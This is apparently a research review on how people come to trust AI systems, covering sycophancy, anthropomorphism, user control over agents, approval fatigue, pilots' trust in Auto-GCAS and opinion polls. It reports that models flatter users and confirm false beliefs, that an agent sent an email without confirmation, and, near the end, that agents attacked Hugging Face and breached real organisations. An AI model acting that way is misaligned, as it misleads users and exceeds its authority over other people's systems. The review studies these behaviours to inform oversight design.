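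A company that trains its models on users' approval can therefore end up training them to agree. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode fits the experiments, in which people's ratings were a poor guide to whether a model was giving honest advice, although it wasn't a controlled experiment itself because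 OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Human likeness

People can also trust a system more because it seems human. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested this in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that steered and controlled its own speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People in the Iris group trusted their car more than those with the nameless self-driving car did. They were also calmer and blamed the car less when another driver caused a crash that they could not have avoided.

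Iris and the nameless car drove equally well, so none of the difference in trust came from driving ability. The researchers added the name, gender and voice together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Drivers who found the car reassuring in a simulator, where no one could get hurt, might still be more cautious in a real one.

Later research suggests that human likeness may do more to make a robot seem helpful than to make it seem safe. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch (2021) pooled 187 results from 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but they did not make robots seem safer or help people do better at their tasks.

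The same thing happens with text and speech. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers that appeared to come from a language model. When a voice also read the answers aloud, people found the system more human and the same information more accurate. Using "I" instead of "the system" also made answers seem more accurate, but only in one of the contexts tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" did not make the search engine seem more human, so the pronoun alone may not make a system seem human.

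Human likeness probably misleads users because it imitates signs that are reliable enough to be useful in people. Someone who explains a tax rule fluently has usually studied it, and someone who sounds hesitant may be guessing. A language model can explain a rule fluently and still get it wrong, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Warmth may even be a sign that a model is less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to be warmer and found that their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Developers could train for accuracy at the same time, so a warm model is not necessarily unreliable. But a user who trusts one model more than another because it is kinder could be trusting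 the less accurate one.

Agreement seems to matter more than human style. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies to imagined disputes sounded human or machine-like, and sycophancy had its effects either way. Some people even prefer a nonhuman helper. The graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed avoided asking teaching assistants for help because they feared looking incompetent. A more human chatbot might bring back some of that embarrassment.

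### Control over plans and actions

People also trust systems more, or at least use them more readily, when they have some control over them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, which suggests that people valued having a say even when it could hardly change the result.

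Control can also improve results if the user catches mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with an AI agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation by calling tools, for example to set an alarm or pay a credit-card bill. The 248 participants were in four groups. One group watched the agent do everything, another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and the fourth could do both. Everyone worked through six tasks, chosen so that three had sound plans and three had flawed ones.

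Neither kind of involvement significantly changed how much people said they trusted the agent, and neither improved calibration. The researchers asked people whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if it was "yes" for a sound plan or "no" for a flawed one. All four groups were calibrated about 50 per cent of the time, which is the score someone would get by saying "yes" to all six original plans. Most people came close to doing that. They trusted the sound plans 75 to 97 per cent of the time, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3 to 27 per cent of the time. The flawed plans looked plausible, and the chance to edit them did not make people more suspicious.

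Involvement had mixed effects on results. This table gives the share of people whose task ended correctly:

| Task | Agent did everything | User checked actions | User edited plan | User did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
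| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless the user split the step. In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who checked its actions could reject it. In both tasks, involving users helped when it gave them a chance to fix the mistake, but most of them still failed to fix it. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse.

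People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who checked actions reported more effort. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to study every step. They might have checked more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

People who were generally inclined to trust automation were slightly worse calibrated about the agent's results, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment, described at the start, such people detected more failures. Neither finding is strong enough to settle whether trusting people supervise machines better or worse.

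The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. A current agent would probably write better plans for these tasks, which changes the value of user control. Edits are more likely to damage a good plan, and a person who has approved many good plans in a row may stop reading them. Researchers would need to observe daily use to find out. People still want control. In a survey of 289 American adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found that people were often happy for an agent to do much of a task if they kept the final say.

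The best design is probably to give users control at the few points where they know something the agent doesn't. A traveller can easily tell whether an itinerary includes the deer park she asked for, but she is less likely to notice that step two of a plan contains two actions. A request for approval is informative if it directs her to the first kind of choice. Asking her to approve everything may make her feel in charge without showing her what to check.

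### Feedback to the system

Users can also exercise control by correcting a system so that it improves. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* reports three experiments on whether giving such feedback changes how accurate people think a system is. The systems stayed 80 per cent accurate whatever users did, so people should have noticed no change.

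In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed photographs in which a system had drawn boxes around faces. Half marked each result as right or wrong, and the other half also corrected the boxes. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, however, neither differed significantly between the groups, though perceived accuracy came close. An earlier study by the same team did find both effects. The likely reason for such effects is that people remember a mistake better after spending time fixing it.

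The researchers told half the people that the system was learning from their feedback, but this made no difference to trust or perceived accuracy. A message such as "thanks, I'll remember that" may therefore increase trust less than its designers hope, although the researchers tested this effect for only about ten minutes.

In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 computer-science students reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some gave no feedback, some corrected its answers, and some also chose which words it should have used. The kind of feedback made no significant difference, but this time everyone thought the system was becoming more accurate.

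The researchers suggest that because choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, people felt they were teaching the system their own way of thinking instead of correcting its mistakes. That may explain why feedback did no harm, but it can't explain why people saw improvement, because the group that gave no feedback saw it too. People may have got used to the system's reasoning. Perceived accuracy drifted down in one task and up in the other while real accuracy stayed the same, so users' impressions can be a poor guide to whether a product is improving.

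### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish rules about some of these features. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also tells them not to flatter people or tell even white lies, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, to avoid sycophancy, and to give firm feedback when someone wants criticism.

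Anthropic and OpenAI want much the same behaviour but justify it differently. Anthropic treats misplaced confidence mainly as a kind of dishonesty, while OpenAI's rule of thumb on uncertainty is based on the effect on the user. Experiments on users can test only reasons of OpenAI's kind, and they support them fairly well. Hedges change what people do, and well-founded hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

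Kim and colleagues' results also match a ranking that OpenAI included in the first Model Spec, in May 2024. From best to worst, the ranking was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When the AI was right, people in the first-person group were correct 92 per cent of the time if it sounded confident and 89 per cent if it hedged, compared with 78 per cent for people who answered the same questions with no AI. When it was wrong, people with no AI were correct 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who saw a hedged answer and 44 per cent for those who saw a confident one. Only the gap between confident and hedged right answers is small enough to doubt. People did worse with a hedged wrong answer than with no AI, which suggests that a model with little idea of the answer should say so and not offer one,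 provided people can look elsewhere, as they could here.

The case against flattery is strong where people ask for personal advice, because flattery raised trust and made people less willing to repair their relationships. The experiments give less support to the idea that candour wins trust. People trusted Naveed and Fain's accurate version somewhat less, and it did not measurably improve their emails. People do rate neutral and supportive replies above flattering ones, which gives some support to Anthropic's hope that a model can be both honest and diplomatic. But none of these experiments directly tested whether a kind tone can make unwelcome advice as trusted as agreement. Researchers could test this by giving people the same criticism and the same praise, each in a warm and a cold tone.

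A published rule is also weak evidence of how a model behaves, so users who rely on one can trust the model too much. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy two months before the company released the sycophantic update it had to withdraw. A year later, in Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 60 per cent when users kept pushing back.

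## Observation of systems in use

Most people in the experiments above used a system for an hour or less and had little to lose if it failed. People who depend on a system for months have more at stake, but they also get used to it. Researchers have followed such people through usage logs and interviews, which show what people do under real conditions. These methods are less reliable for explaining why people act as they do, because experienced users also differ from new users in ways other than experience.

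### How supervision changes with experience

Some of the most detailed logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked the user to approve each action unless she switched this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

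Anthropic suggests that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users who switch off approvals are still supervising the agent.

The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose experience affects only which method people choose, not how often they interrupt once they have chosen it, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the rate to rise from 5 to 9 per cent, users would have to interrupt in about 21 per cent of turns when the agent runs freely and 1 per cent when they approve each action, which is a very large gap. Another likely cause, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more human input.

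Interruptions are also a rough measure of vigilance. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for 500,000 of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest kind of habituation, in which people stop looking. But a user can look less often and still interrupt more if the work is harder and some of the mistakes are obvious. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, and a count of interruptions doesn't include the mistakes they miss.

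Self-selection is a bigger problem. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or got poor results from it, would mostly have stopped using it long before then.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, suggests that novices may be more likely to leave. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed new to the task abandoned it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Each prompt from an expert also set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Heavy users may therefore give the agent more freedom partly because they are better at telling it what to do. Comparing the early and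 late sessions of the same heavy users would remove much of this problem.

There is some evidence that the extra freedom was warranted. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also suggests that users in general give agents less autonomy than they could handle, which would be undertrust. It cites a test in which one of its models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a person's working time and the other the agent's running time. A success rate of only 50% is also a poor reason to leave the model unsupervised.

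Independent logs give less support to the idea that people step in more as they hand over more work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their work. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code that developers kept rose from under 20 to over 50 per cent. Yet the rate at which users interrupted Claude Code stayed stable, at 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's figures, because *SWE-chat* measured change over calendar time and not as each user gained experience, and a user can let an agent write all the code while still approving every action.

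These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, and did so about equally often however much of the code it wrote. But they could object only to problems they noticed. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, as counted by an automated scanner, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Differences between the projects may account for some of that gap. Developers also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65 per cent) than when they shared the writing (56 per cent). Baumann and colleagues note that either the code was better or people examined it less.

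### What an approval is worth

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would, by default, use an automated check for many users instead of asking them to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with figures on how people respond to requests for approval. Users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

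A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests, because most real requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users often reject a plan only because they want the work done another way, which is theirs to decide, but they may have no idea whether a long command is safe. In the experiment on editing plans described earlier, people seldom doubted even flawed plans, but those plans were for tasks the researchers had chosen, not for the participants' own projects.

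Anthropic tried to measure attention more directly through a research company, which had 1,053 paid testers work on code with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. By then, testers refused the dangerous command hardly more often than ordinary customers refuse requests in general.

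Testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose agent can reach her company's database. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect which testers saw the request late. Testers who click through quickly see more requests, so those who had already seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish results that made human approval look weak.

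Even so, the decline fits the laboratory finding that busy people miss the failures of automation that rarely fails. Simon Willison, an independent developer, also accepts that people tire of confirming actions, though he has other concerns about the change. Approving requests without reading them can be sensible, depending on the possible harm. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds, a user spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous request she meets. That is worth the time if the danger is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a lost afternoon's work.

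*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when reviewers approve an agent's proposals without thinking, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends that firms record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends that firms test reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, blocking these before they take effect. A bank that did this with its own staff and transactions would learn more than it could from Anthropic's testers.

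In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), programmers who found monitoring an agent more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Difficult projects could cause both. In 59 per cent of the answers about giving agents more autonomy, programmers wanted an agent with limits on what it can do, one whose actions they can see, or one whose actions they can undo. Limits and an undo button have the advantage of working even when the user isn't paying attention.

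### Regretting a competent action

People who are new to agents can want approval requests very much. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer-science students delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. This was a controlled session of about 45 minutes with made-up documents and a test email account, so it shows first reactions and not habits. After each task, students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

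| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students' trust in the agent varied by task. They trusted it least with the email, which it sent without showing them first, and all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of that task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her approval. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

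The researchers suggest that people want to be asked before an agent takes an action that is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't make them want this. Checking an assignment had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so part of the lost trust may have been disappointment with the result.

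Whether the agent exceeded its authority is also debatable. The task was to write and send an email, but one student who had told the agent to send it still thought it should have waited, in case the student wanted to change something. People may not know the limits of what they have authorised until they see the result, so those limits may be hard to set in advance.

These students might well start approving requests without reading them too after a few months. Asking only before actions that nobody can undo would be a reasonable compromise. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. Requests that rare might hold people's attention, although neither study tested this.

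### Using a system that fails

Outside coding, some people keep using AI heavily after failures that might have put them off. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries of notable experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Nearly all the use studied involved chatbots, because agents were not yet widespread.

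One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil much more of her potential, and the failure mattered little to her in comparison. Many participants similarly said that AI made them more able to shape their own lives, and this sense of agency mattered more to them than accuracy or consistency.

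Beacock and colleagues found that people's enthusiasm for AI and use of it surged at the start, and that later failures did little to reverse this. They argue that people were judging how AI made them feel about themselves, and hardly judging the machine. This finding contradicts Muir's model and Guo and Yang's numerical model, both described earlier, in which trust builds gradually through successes and drops after failures.

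The contradiction is clear for use but less clear for trust. A medical student whose chatbot had made up a figure in its investment advice laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". He relied on the chatbot without believing it was reliable, which Lee and See's account allows. A salesman said that a small risk of error was worth taking when an error would do little harm. Both men thought the chatbot was helpful overall, so they trusted it to help them but doubted its accuracy.

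An early surge need not be irrational either. Someone who photographs a broken door and immediately gets the name of the part she needs has learned a lot from one success. Because a chatbot does so many different things, its failure at a presentation is weak evidence of how well it explains a medical diagnosis. Muir developed her model for machines with a much narrower job, where each failure is evidence about the next attempt at the same task.

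The sample also understates the importance of failures, because Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. The evidence on how use had grown came largely from participants' recollections. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employs several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues nonetheless warn openly that the gains people feel may be illusory or may weaken their abilities over time, a worry that several participants shared.

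People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and drifted away from friends called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". A teacher with a settled life and a strong circle of friends used his for lesson plans and emails. The woman may have been right that the chatbot was better than having no one to ask, but she also had fewer people who might notice its bad advice.

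### Pilots and a system that rarely acts

Fighter pilots may be much less forgiving. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that a crash into the ground is imminent. The pilot may be unconscious or disoriented, so the system doesn't wait for approval. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to follow operational pilots for four years as they got used to the system.

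In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year of interviews and conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism, but their trust took account of the lives the system had saved. They blamed its faults on hardware problems, which may have helped them keep trusting how it decided when to act. If they were right about the cause, this was sensible, because a broken sensor in one aircraft is little evidence about the software in another.

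*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which a prominent reason pilots trusted the system was that it didn't interfere when they didn't need it. One pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. This was a prediction, and Ho and colleagues found that activations had not harmed the system's reputation.

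It makes sense that pilots differ from chatbot users, who get useful help many times a day and so have many successes to weigh against a failure. Most pilots will never need Auto-GCAS to save them, so in their own experience the system almost always just stays out of the way. One unwanted manoeuvre at low altitude would stand out, and could be dangerous. Evidence that the system works has to come mostly from other pilots' stories, so its reputation, which is fairly well founded, matters more than usual.

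Trust in a safety system can also change the behaviour that the system is meant to make safer. Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate when such a system will intervene could change how they fly. If pilots began using the cue to judge how low they could fly, they would lose some of the safety margin that the system was meant to add.

### Drivers who have to keep watching

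Auto-GCAS steps in when the pilot fails, but in a partly automated car the driver has to step in when the car fails, much as a programmer has to catch an agent's bad command. The driver's behaviour can be as hard to interpret as a programmer's click on "approve". If she looks at her phone more often after a month, she may have come to trust the car's driving, or she may only have learned how long she can look away before the car warns her.

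A quick response to a warning would be poor evidence that a driver was watching the road. A driver who knows when the warnings come could touch the wheel in time and go straight back to her phone. To tell whether she was watching, researchers would need to record where she looked between warnings.

Passengers in a robotaxi do not supervise the driving, so they rely on the car mainly by choosing to get in. Records of repeat rides would show how often they make that choice, but the choice depends on price and waiting time as well as trust.

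## Surveys of what people say they trust

Surveys can reach people who refuse to ride in robotaxis, while ride records leave them out. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) describes a January 2025 poll by AAA, an American motoring organisation, in which six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 per cent would trust riding in one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier.

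The same drivers were much keener on automation that helps them drive. According to FI Magazine, 53 per cent would not hail a robotaxi, but 64 per cent definitely or probably wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car. Automatic braking also acts without the driver's input, so these people weren't rejecting automation in general. They may have had less to lose from a system that takes over for a second than from one that does all the driving.

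### Output, safety, makers and government

Headlines about "trust in AI" can refer to trust in a system's output, its safety, the company that made it or the government that oversees it, and a person may trust one of these but not another.

Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked how much of the time they thought they "can trust the information generated by AI". Most or almost all of the time was the answer of 21 per cent, while 49 per cent said only some of the time and 27 per cent said hardly ever.

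The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), compares people's views of AI's output with their views of its safety. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting network KPMG. When asked "How willing are you to trust AI", 46 per cent were at least somewhat willing. But 65 per cent thought AI could provide accurate output and a helpful service, and 52 per cent thought it safe and ethical to use. In Finland, half thought AI helpful and only a third thought it safe and secure.

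People trust AI companies less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45 per cent had none. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but that question also covers businesses that use someone else's AI, such as banks and supermarkets. Britons seem no fonder of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants.

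The answer options can make the same opinion look like trust or distrust. In the richer countries that Gillespie and colleagues studied, 30 per cent of people had high confidence that big technology companies would develop and use AI in the public interest, and another 34 per cent had moderate confidence. A newspaper could report either that 64 per cent had confidence in these companies or that only 30 per cent had high confidence.

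Many people want governments to control AI but doubt that they will do it well. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults, and two-thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Even so, in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, technology companies came fourth among the bodies that Americans wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and national regulators. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 people, 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they would mainly protect the public.

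Opinions of government may still affect trust in AI itself. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who thought their country's AI rules were adequate were considerably more willing to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67. However, 83 per cent of people did not know of any law or policy on AI there, so most can't have been judging the rules on their content. General confidence in institutions may have raised both their opinion of the rules and their willingness to trust AI, in which case better rules would not necessarily produce more trust.

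### Why people use what they say they don't trust

In the 47 countries, 66 per cent of people used AI regularly or semi-regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used AI without being willing to trust it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic, which means at least 30 per cent had done so without trusting its information most of the time.

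The gap between people's use of AI and their trust in it is growing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while their trust in its information hardly changed. Gillespie and colleagues found that across 17 countries, between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, but the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent.

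Trust can't explain why use of AI has risen, but it may help explain who uses it. In the 47 countries, people who trusted AI more also used it more, with a correlation of 0.48. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, shows that India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust and use at work, while Germany ranks low on both.

One explanation is that AI can be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose a right answer saves someone ten minutes and a wrong one wastes only five, because she quickly spots the mistake. A chatbot that is right only 40 per cent of the time will still save her a minute per question on average. She can sensibly use it every day and tell a pollster that she trusts it only some of the time. Her use of AI is consistent with her limited trust in it, although one of the academics who worked on the Quinnipiac poll called the contradiction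 between use and trust striking.

This explanation works only if people notice the errors, and many don't check for them. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. People who say they have little trust in AI may therefore still use it carelessly.

Another explanation is that people trust AI for some tasks and use it mostly for those. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about one kind of AI, which allows a partial test. For AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, 52 per cent were willing to trust it, compared with 42 per cent for AI used in hiring and promotion. But the figure for generative AI, which includes chatbots, was 44 per cent, almost the same as the 45 per cent for AI in general. If people mostly distrusted AI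 that they didn't use, they should have trusted chatbots more. The question about generative AI may have been too broad to show this, since it covers both recipes and legal advice.

### What people would hand to an agent

Wheeler and colleagues asked about much narrower tasks in the survey mentioned earlier, which they ran between April and July 2026. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole thing. These are the results for three areas, with the average on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it):

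| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Trust also varied by task. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. Those who trusted the agent more also wanted to delegate more to it. An extra point of trust went with an increase of 0.47 on the delegation scale, compared with 0.07 for an extra point of expected savings. This is some evidence against the idea that people would use agents they don't trust if doing so saved them money. However, the question was about saving money, and many people use AI to save time.

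People worried about privacy as much in personal finance as in mental health, but were more willing to delegate their finances. Privacy concerns did not predict delegation once the researchers controlled for trust and other factors. People also had reasons unrelated to trust for keeping a task themselves. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. For example, someone who loves cooking may trust an agent's recipes but still want to plan dinner themselves.

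People most often wanted to hand over the entire task in communication, at 25.3 per cent. This seems to conflict with the OpenClaw study, in which students trusted the agent least with an email, but that agent had sent the email without showing it to them. People may be happy to delegate the writing as long as they can still decide what is sent. One person in Wheeler's survey wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

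The differences between areas are more reliable than the overall levels. Everyone in the sample had used AI, and 62 per cent had a positive attitude towards it, so the general population would probably delegate less. On average, fewer than 60 people judged each task, which is too few to rank all 45. Participants were also imagining an agent that could do the whole job, and some might trust a real one less after seeing it make a mistake.

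### Whether people are thinking of themselves or of society

Surveys might also find low trust because people answer with society in mind, but use AI for their own purposes. Someone who worries about what AI will do to elections may still like the way it summarises her meetings. People do distinguish between society and themselves when asked about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

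This explains pessimism about AI better than it explains low trust. Gillespie and colleagues asked people about their own willingness to trust AI, Quinnipiac asked about the information AI produces, and both found low trust. In March, 55 per cent of Americans also expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, so they are not only worried about other people.

The most plausible explanation is that people use AI because they find it useful, but choose tasks where mistakes do little harm or someone else can catch them. When they say they don't trust it, they probably mean they wouldn't let it work alone. Quinnipiac's March poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. A pollster might count those who wouldn't rely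 on the AI alone as distrustful, although most of them would want its opinion.

### Whether the agent incidents changed opinion

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had acted far outside their authority. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations because of badly configured tests.

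Polls show little sign that this changed what Americans think of AI. The best comparison comes from the two Quinnipiac polls of 2026, which both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, while the share who said more good stayed at 34 per cent. If the September sample was about as large as March's, chance could account for a difference of nearly five points either way, so the polls can't rule out a small rise in pessimism.

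The larger shift came before the incidents. The share who expected more harm than good was 44 per cent in April 2025 and nine points higher in September 2026, but the whole rise had happened by March 2026. Comparing only the first and last figures could wrongly suggest that the agents caused it. Gallup, using a different question, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, while trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent. Semafor reported these results in late July, so Gallup had probably finished most of its interviews before the incidents were widely known.

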